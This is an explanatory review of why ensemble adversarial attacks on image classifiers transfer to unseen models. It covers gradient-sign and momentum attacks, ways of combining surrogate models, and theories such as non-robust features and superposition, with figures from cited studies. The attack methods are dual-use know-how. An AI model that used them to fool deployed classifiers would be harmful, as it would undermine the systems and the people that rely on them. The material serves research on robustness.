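# Why Ensemble Adversarial Attacks Transfer to Unseen Models: Theory and Evidence

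## What is an ensemble transfer attack, and what should a theory of it explain?

An ensemble transfer attack fools a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot look inside. The attacker gathers several other models built for the same task, finds one small change to an input that makes those models fail, and submits the changed input to the target model, which often fails too. Almost all the research deals with image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs.

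The changed input is an *adversarial example*. The attacker may alter the picture only within a *perturbation budget*, written ε, so that a person would still see the same object. Most studies cap the change to any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, sets this cap at 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other studies cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, measured across all the pixels. The models that the attacker has full access to are *surrogate models*, and the unseen one is the *target model*. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance, such as "sea lion" for a picture of a pug.

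The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial examples that fool the target model, but papers calculate it differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calculates the share only among examples that already fool the surrogate. *TRS* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) counts a transfer only if both models labeled the original picture correctly and both mislabel the changed one. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, which can overstate an attack's success. One of their target models, a network hardened by training on adversarial examples, mislabeled about 40% of the pictures under even the weakest attacks, and it would presumably have made some of those errors without any attack.

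### One step against one classifier, and against two

Every classifier of this kind comes with a *loss*, a number that grows as the probability the model gives to the true label shrinks. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attack leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. The *input gradient* shows how to do this: for each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

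x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

An example with two features instead of thousands of pixels shows how the attack works. Classifier A multiplies the features by 3 and −1, adds a constant of −1.5 to get a score, and predicts "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (1, 1), whose true label is yes, the score is 0.5, which the logistic function converts to a 62% probability of yes. The gradient of the loss is then −(1 − 0.62) times the weights, or about (−1.13, 0.38). With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the first feature by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. The score drops to −1.5, and A predicts "no". As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, for a classifier this simple, no other change within the budget lowers the score more.

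A second surrogate, B, has weights 2 and 2 and the same starting score. The step that succeeded against A doesn't change B's score, because the change in the first feature lowers it by 1 point and the change in the second raises it by 1. To attack both surrogates, the attacker averages their losses and follows the gradient of that average. B's gradient is (−0.76, −0.76), so the average gradient is (−0.94, −0.19), and the attack now lowers both features. The table gives the scores of A and B, and of two classifiers, C and D, that the attacker never saw. A negative score means the attack succeeded.

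| Classifier | Weights | Score at the start | After a step against A alone | After a step against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (surrogate) | 3, −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B (surrogate) | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| C (unseen) | 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| D (unseen) | 1, −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The joint step does less damage to A than A's own step did, but it fools B and C. It makes D more confident in the right answer, even though the step against A alone would have fooled D. Whether unseen models mostly resemble C or D depends on which models people train, and can't be calculated from A and B.

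Half a unit is a large change to a feature whose value is 1, but an attack on an image can change each feature much less because there are so many of them. If each of n pixel values changes by ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays the same. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied this one-step attack to a logistic classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

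### How the method came about

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two disjoint halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes somewhat, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. They also measured how strongly each layer of a network can magnify a small disturbance, but said this was not an attempt to explain the transfer.

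Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transferability to attack systems run by other people. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a substitute on its answers, and crafted adversarial examples against the substitute. The Amazon classifier mislabeled 96.19% of these examples, and one hosted by Google mislabeled 88.94%. In laboratory tests across different kinds of model, the results varied widely. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples, mislabeled 91.43% of the examples crafted against logistic regression. A deep neural network mislabeled as few as 0.82% of those crafted against one of the other models.

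Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the first ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. When they crafted targeted examples on a single ImageNet network, other networks assigned the chosen label at most 4% of the time. They then took five networks, held one out, and crafted each example against the other four together. The held-out network assigned the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on the network. These examples distorted the image more than the single-surrogate ones (by about 30 pixel steps on average instead of 23), but Liu and colleagues had already found that extra distortion alone did not improve targeted transfer from a single surrogate. In the untargeted case, the ensemble needed less distortion than one surrogate and fooled the held-out network at least 94% of the time.

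They tried it because they hypothesized that an image that stays adversarial for several models is more likely to be adversarial for another model.

### Three ways to combine surrogates, and what momentum adds

Liu and colleagues averaged the surrogates' probabilities. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this with two alternatives. One averages the *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. The other averages the losses, as in the toy case above. With K surrogates and weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, the attacker raises one of these quantities:

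- for probabilities, −log(Σ wₖpₖ), where pₖ is the probability that surrogate k gives the true label;
- for logits, the ordinary loss computed from the averaged logits Σ wₖlₖ;
- for losses, Σ wₖLₖ.

The three methods divide the attacker's effort differently among the surrogates. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the surrogates have equal weights, and pₖ is the probability surrogate k assigns to the true label. Averaging losses multiplies each surrogate's score gradient by 1 − pₖ, averaging probabilities multiplies it by pₖ(1 − pₖ), and averaging logits treats all surrogates alike. If one surrogate is already fooled, with p = 0.1, and another still has p = 0.99, averaging losses puts 90 times as much weight on the fooled one, averaging probabilities puts about nine times as much, and averaging logits weights both equally. An attack on the average loss therefore puts most of its effort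 into models it has already fooled.

That may be part of the reason logits worked best. Dong and colleagues held out each of four ImageNet networks in turn and attacked the other three. Averaging logits gave the best results on the held-out network every time, though by modest margins. With Inception-v3 held out, their strongest attack had a success rate of 87.9% with logits, 83.3% with probabilities and 81.9% with losses. With ResNet-152 held out, the figures were 69.6%, 67.0% and 65.2%.

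Momentum addresses a different trouble. An attacker can replace the single gradient step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time, and this raises the loss on the surrogates much further. It also tends to spoil the transfer. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, Dong and colleagues fooled that network 72.3% of the time with one step and 100% of the time with ten, but on the unseen Inception-v4 the rate fell from 28.2% to 22.8%. They called this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorizes its training data. Their remedy was to keep a running total of past gradients, each scaled to a common size, and to step along the signs of the total:

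gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + (scaled gradient at step t),  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here α is the size of each small step and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Directions that recur from step to step accumulate, while those that flip back and forth cancel, as the second feature's contributions partly did between A and B. With μ = 1, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, and the surrogate still misclassified every example. Dong and colleagues offered two explanations, both consistent with these success rates. The steadier path may carry the example past small regions where only the surrogate fails, or it may lead to a larger total change within the same cap on each pixel.

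Logit averaging and momentum together won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The contest's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), justifies attacking an ensemble by saying that an example that fools all its members "is more likely to generalize and fool additional models". This explanation is circular because it restates what the experiments had found. Dong and colleagues went a little further. They suggested that crafting an adversarial example is like training a model, with the surrogates as the training data, so more surrogates should help for the same reason that more data does.

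### Regularities in need of an explanation

Later experiments have confirmed that more surrogates usually help. The targets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark included two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The momentum attack fooled ViT 14.5% of the time and Swin 28.1% of the time when its only surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. With four convolutional surrogates and the same budget, the basic ensemble attack fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3% of the time. But the comparison does not isolate the number of surrogates, because the three added surrogates also differ from ResNet-50 in design.

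The choice of surrogates also matters a good deal. Ghost Networks, a method that creates many variants of a surrogate by randomly disabling some of its units and perturbing its connections, reached only 18.2% on ViT in the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too little variety among the variants. But a method that draws its models from a probability distribution fitted around a surrogate reached 53.7%, well above the ordinary ensemble of four, so the number of architectures does not measure the kind of variety that helps.

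Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. One attack in the benchmark, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before computing each gradient, made ViT mislabel the picture 54.3% of the time, but its targeted version produced the chosen label only 4.4% of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an untargeted attack on an ImageNet model can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. Liu and colleagues found a further reason when they mapped how five networks label the pictures on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. The region of correct labels ended in much the same place for all five, but farther out the networks assigned different wrong labels. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that models agree more about where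 the correct label stops applying than about which wrong label replaces it.

Transfer also varies across architectures in ways that similarity between models does not fully explain. The single-surrogate attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT 14.5% of the time and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, which fits the idea that similar models share weaknesses. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, examples crafted on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples crafted on the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Transfer rates can also differ by direction. At nearly equal distortion, examples crafted on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while examples crafted on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. A theory based only on how similar two models are cannot explain this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions.

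Eight years after the first report of transfer, Yang and colleagues wrote that a rigorous explanation was "still lacking in the literature", and they set out to prove limits on transfer between two models. Four years later, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* that the ensemble case still had no theory to explain two well-documented effects, the benefit of more surrogates and the benefit of more diverse surrogates. They proposed one based on how far an example falls short of the most transferable example possible. Their analysis covers attacks that average the surrogates' losses, the version that usually transferred least in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

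Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, describe most existing methods as "heuristically designed and intuitively justified". They also object to applying standard learning theory unchanged, because its guarantees assume that test cases come from the same source as training cases. An attacker who crafts examples on ResNet-50 to fool ViT breaks that assumption. Researchers presenting a new theory have an incentive to say that little theory exists, but the three papers identify real gaps in different areas: pairs of models, ensembles, and targets unlike the surrogates.

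### Three questions inside one "why"

People who ask why these attacks transfer may want to know why separately trained models share weaknesses, a question about the models that would arise even if nobody attacked them. In the toy case, the models shared a weakness by construction, because all four classifiers gave the first feature a positive weight. Transfer between real networks is puzzling because Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly orthogonal. The direction that increases one network's loss fastest is therefore almost unrelated to the direction that does so for another, yet adversarial examples still transfer between them.

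Even if models share weaknesses, an attack on an ensemble might not exploit them. An image with 150,000 adjustable values has plenty of room for a perturbation that fools four surrogates for four unrelated reasons, by combining changes that each exploit a flaw specific to one model. Such a perturbation would fool the whole ensemble but could be useless against a fifth model. Nearly perpendicular gradients make this more of a concern, since their average is then little more than a sum of model-specific directions. A theory should explain what steers the attack away from these perturbations, or why they are rarer than they seem.

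A theory should also explain the size of the effect. A proof that more surrogates tighten an upper limit on failure gives the direction of a trend, but the limit can be correct and still too loose to predict anything. Attacks built on the same four surrogates fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3% of the time. Both targets are transformers and the budget was the same, so the theory would have to predict this difference before anyone ran the attack.

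## Why would separately trained models share the same weaknesses?

Adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on different images from different starting weights, and Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers. Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Both are accidents of how a complicated model fits its data and should differ from one network to the next, so transfer is evidence against these explanations. Later explanations are based on something the networks have in common: nearly linear behavior, fragile patterns in the data, the crowding of many features into few dimensions, or the function that the networks compute.

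### Nearly linear behavior

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favor nearly linear components because they make training easier. A common example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected tiny changes to the input to add up in these networks much as they do in a linear classifier.

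Linearity would also help an attack work across different models, because the direction of a perturbation would matter more than its exact endpoint. A perturbation would raise the loss if it pointed even partly along the gradient, and it would succeed if it were long enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 step by step in the direction of their one-step attack, the model misclassified it over long continuous stretches rather than in scattered pockets. A second model with similar weights should fail along much of the same path. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that the weights are similar because every network trained on a task resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier changes little when trained on a different sample of the data.

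To test this, they crafted adversarial digits on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and then ran two simpler models on the same digits. One was softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored prototypes and is far from linear. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks did so 54.3% of the time.

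The higher agreement with the linear model fits the hypothesis. But with nine wrong digits to choose from, the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also far above chance, and it agreed with softmax regression almost as often (53.6%). Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that the RBF network is itself partly linear, though they conceded that linearity does not explain every mistake that models share. This agreement could also mean that any model is more likely to choose some wrong digits than others, since a badly written 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0.

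The main difficulty for the linear explanation is that networks are less linear along the path of an attack than it assumes. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That may be too strong, because the number of regions shows how often the slope changes but not by how much, and a network whose slope changes often but only slightly can still be nearly linear.

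Liu and colleagues found that gradients from different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular, which is harder to explain. If all these networks resembled one linear classifier, their gradients should point in roughly the same direction. In high dimensions, though, nearly perpendicular gradients can still be more aligned than chance. Two random directions among 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03, or an angle of 88 degrees, would be ten times the chance level. A step along one model's gradient would then raise the other model's loss, but only 3% as fast as a step of the same length along the other model's own gradient. Similar weights could therefore explain transfer only if the perturbation budget is far larger than the smallest change that fools the first model.

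### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the common cause is in the data. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Suppose every cat picture in a collection has certain pixels one step brighter than average (on a scale from 0 to 255), and every dog picture has them one step darker. No person would notice the pattern, but a classifier that averages enough of these pixels can reliably tell cats from dogs. An attacker who may change each pixel by eight steps can easily reverse the pattern. Separately trained networks would all learn it because it is in the data, so the same perturbation would fool them all.

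Ilyas and colleagues made this precise for tasks with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

- useful: the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0;
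- robustly useful: the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach is at least γ, for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful, but the attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative. The brightness pattern is an example.

To show that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". When the target classes were random, a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations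 must therefore have contained features that also help to classify normal photographs.

In the random version, the attack might also add a trace of visible cat-like structure that the network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this by always moving each class to the next one in a fixed order. Every picture labeled "cat" then showed something from the same other class, so a network that relied on visible shapes would do badly on normal photographs. The trained network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

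Ilyas and colleagues also linked the features to transfer. They trained five architectures on the fixed-order pictures, which were made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on normal photographs after this training, the more often adversarial examples crafted on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. With only five architectures, the result is suggestive at best, but this is one of the few tests that relate an explanation to differences in transfer rates. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier proved that simple models share weaknesses under certain conditions on the data. They had also found that the directions that fool different models overlap a good deal, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the overlap consists of non-robust features.

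Some adversarial examples, however, carry no such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common these examples are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting examples on four more copies of the network, trained in the same way from different random starts. If the copies' average output barely changed, they classed the example as an *adversarial bug*, a weakness specific to one network. By their loosest cutoff, bugs made up 64.3% of successful examples when the attacker could change each pixel by 1 step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8.

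This measure alone cannot prove that the remaining examples exploit features, because it defines features by transfer. The independent evidence comes from repeating the relabeling experiment. Crawford and colleagues crafted examples that fooled the attacked network but that the four copies still classified correctly, and trained a new network on them.

| Relabeled CIFAR-10 training pictures | Accuracy on normal photographs, random targets | Accuracy on normal photographs, fixed targets |
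|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Examples crafted not to transfer, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing from the examples that did not transfer. Small changes also usually stopped these examples from working. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored them slightly, the attacked network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after the same changes.

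The exception may matter less for transfer attacks than it first appears, because bugs had almost disappeared at 8 steps per pixel, half of what Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows. But Crawford and colleagues compared only copies of one architecture. A vision transformer might make little use of features that all copies of a ResNet-50 share, which would fit the poor transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT.

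Researchers also dispute how far the data alone account for vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that classified 21.9% of attacked pictures correctly, at an attack strength where a normal network got none right. When Crawford and colleagues ran their version of the experiment, accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3 steps per pixel but only 2.0% at 8 steps, where the adversarially trained network still managed 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the gap to non-robust features that the rebuilding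 did not fully remove, because they found that a network trained on the rebuilt pictures goes back to using them.

### Many features in few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and many researchers think of each learned concept as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that needs more has to use some that are not perpendicular to each other, an arrangement called *superposition*. For instance, the final layer of ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

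Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that these angles create weaknesses. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is active to degree aᵢ, and each direction has length 1, then a network that tries to read feature j gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

Interference is the sum of the unintended effects that active features have on a model's score. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features, choosing them so that their interference all pushes the score in the same direction.

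Two small networks from the paper's appendix show why the arrangement of class directions matters for transfer. Each has three inputs, one per class, and represents them in two dimensions. In both, class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). Class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2 in the first network and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. To push the output from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes each input in proportion to how far its direction agrees with (−1, 1), the difference between the two class directions. The three inputs change in the ratio −1 : 1 : 0 on the first network and −1 : 1 : −√2 on the second, where the third input gets the largest change. An attack built for either network has only 71% of the effect on the other that an equally large attack built for that network would have. If one network were a rotated copy of the other, the angles between classes would match and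 attacks would transfer with full effect.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each group of inputs gave evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence, so they could recompute the true answer after every perturbation. They trained networks to solve the task through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The attacks they found closely matched the theoretical optimum, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

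How often attacks transferred depended on correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs came in linked pairs, the rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. All of these networks had learned the same task accurately, so accuracy on a shared task is not enough to produce shared weaknesses, at least in this setting.

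In tests on real images, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the final step of vision transformers. They used the angles between classes in that final step to predict which unrelated classes an attack would disturb. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The angles were also similar across networks trained from different random starts.

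Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add evidence that superposition and adversarial vulnerability influence each other. In small artificial networks, more superposition went with greater vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. It rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

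This evidence is limited because Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the artificial task. Their image experiments show that interference shapes attacks, but not that it makes them transfer. Widening the layer also did not make the vision transformers much safer. Under attack, they classified 11.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest, where interference predicted little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out low capacity as the cause of the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that interference in the final layer is not the main cause in these networks. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures, the arrangement of the classes varied at random from run to run. If that arrangement governed transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks, but they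 did not test this. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### The same function with different hidden layers

Two networks can also have completely different internal values and still give the same output for every image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to distinguish attacks that change the input from attacks that directly change a network's internal values.

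Suppose the hidden layer of one network turns a picture into the values (0.5, 2), and the network multiplies them by the weights w = (1, 0) to get a score. The score is 0.5, and anything above zero means "yes". A second network has the same hidden layer rotated by 90 degrees. It turns the same picture into (2, −0.5) and uses the weights (0, −1), so its score is also 0.5. The two scores match for every picture.

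An attacker with access to the first network's hidden values adds (−1, 0) to them. They become (−0.5, 2), the score drops to −0.5, and the answer changes to "no". Adding the same (−1, 0) inside the second network gives (1, −0.5) and leaves the score at 0.5, so this attack does not transfer. If the attacker instead changes the picture so that the first network's hidden values become (−0.5, 2), the second network's values become (2, 0.5). Both scores then drop to −0.5, so this attack transfers.

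For other rotations, the best internal attack on the first network keeps a fraction cos θ of its effect on the second, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. In the example, θ is 90 degrees, so the attack has no effect on the second network. Gupta and colleagues proved that a random rotation is as likely to reverse the effect as to preserve its direction. Ignoring sign, the fraction averages about √(2/(πH)) for a hidden layer with H values, or 3.5% when H is 512.

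They tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Using 20 pictures of one class, they crafted a single perturbation meant to make networks assign all of them to another chosen class. Perturbations of the pictures fooled unseen networks about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the hidden layers worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. They occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks had presumably diverged least. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where attacks on internal representations transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

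Attacking three, five or seven networks instead of one made no apparent difference. The ten networks had the same design and training data, and an attack on one already worked nearly as well on the others. Extra surrogates therefore had little to add, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where ensembles helped. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar with twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. As a group, the twelve mislabeled 91.1% of examples crafted against all of them and 87.9% of those crafted against a single member.

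This argument explains why different internals need not prevent transfer, but not why transfer happens, because it starts from two networks that compute exactly the same function. Real networks mostly agree on ordinary pictures, and the argument doesn't explain why they also agree on perturbed ones. In Stevinson and colleagues' task with independent inputs, accurate networks usually did not agree on perturbed inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

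### Where the explanations agree and conflict

These explanations overlap. A network can be nearly linear around a picture, rely on a faint texture that predicts "cat", and store that texture in a direction that isn't perpendicular to its direction for "dog". Any of these could make two networks respond alike to a perturbed picture, which is all that Gupta and colleagues' argument requires. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabeling experiment in terms of superposition. They suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a network that trains on them still learns something about the real classes. If they are right, either fragile features in the data or interference inside the network could explain the experiment's result.

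The two ideas conflict over what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget, regardless of which network uses the feature. For Stevinson and colleagues, it depends on how each network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. Giving a network more room to store features while keeping the data fixed should therefore help only if superposition causes the fragility. Doing so removed every adversarial example in the artificial task but hardly helped the vision transformers. The transformer result favors fragile features in the data, unless the interference that matters is in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues did not widen.

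The explanations also differ on when transfer should begin. If transfer depends on useful features, it should begin only after networks have learned them. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured the angle between the attack directions of two networks learning to tell cats from dogs. Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as for any two random directions. After each network had trained for one step on different pictures, the angle was below 40 degrees, though both networks were still right only 50% of the time. BenShmuel found that the first weight updates point in similar directions despite the different pictures, and that the attack directions follow the weights. This is closer to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation based on similar weights than to the one based on learned features.

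The result is less decisive than it seems, because a network that calls every picture a cat also scores 50%, even if its weights have begun to pick up a real difference between cats and dogs. BenShmuel also counted an angle of 140 degrees as 40, although at 140 degrees a step that harms one network would help the other. He regards the effect as separate from the transfer that develops later in training, though it may influence that transfer.

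None of these explanations is enough for an attacker to design an ensemble. If all networks resembled a single linear classifier, one surrogate would nearly be enough, and others would only average out its peculiarities. If fragile features matter, the attacker should choose surrogates that use the same features as the target, and researchers have tried adversarially trained surrogates partly for this reason. But the attacker can use the relabeling experiment to compare architectures only if they know the target's architecture. Superposition depends on the angles between features. Stevinson and colleagues could read these angles directly only in the final layer, and an attacker can't see them in an unknown target. Gupta and colleagues' result favors perturbing the input, which ensemble transfer attacks on image classifiers already do.

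Knowing how similar each surrogate is to the target is not enough to show which pair makes the better ensemble. Suppose that two surrogates each share half of the target's weaknesses. If they share the same half, one change can fool all three models, and the second surrogate mainly confirms that the weakness is not specific to the first. If they share different halves, the attacker has to split the perturbation budget between two changes, although either would work on the target.

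## What can be proved about transfer between two models?

Researchers who have access to both models can measure how much the models' weaknesses overlap, and for some models and data they can prove that an overlap must exist. Most of these proofs concern one surrogate and one target. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used geometry to count the independent directions in which a perturbation fools both models.

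### Counting shared directions

The one-step attack uses a single direction, that of the gradient. Other directions also work if they lean far enough toward it. Suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the model changes its answer. If the loss is nearly linear, a step of length ε along the gradient g raises it by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. A step of the same length in another direction then succeeds if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least

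κ = γ / (ε‖g‖).

The ratio κ is the perturbation size needed along the gradient divided by the attacker's budget. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its lemma requires it this way round.) A direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least κ. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/κ² of these directions can work. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many always exist if the input has enough dimensions. If the attacker's budget is five times what the gradient direction requires, κ is 0.2, and 25 perpendicular directions work, each about 78 degrees from the gradient.

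They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and perturbations of length up to 5. They used one pair of convolutional networks and one pair of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

| Average result per digit | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
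| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

Only 15% of the separate directions transferred between the convolutional networks, but 63% of the mixtures fooled the target. This is probably because each direction is partly aligned with the gradient, and mixing them gives a direction more closely aligned with it than any of them alone.

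The counts depend on the search method, so the shared space for the fully connected pair has at least about 25 dimensions. A search confined to the region where the surrogate is exactly linear found only 2.58 directions per digit, and its examples transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for examples from a single gradient step. Beyond images, another search used Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. It found an average of 42 separate sets of at most ten changes that fooled a malware detector, and 22 of them also fooled a second detector.

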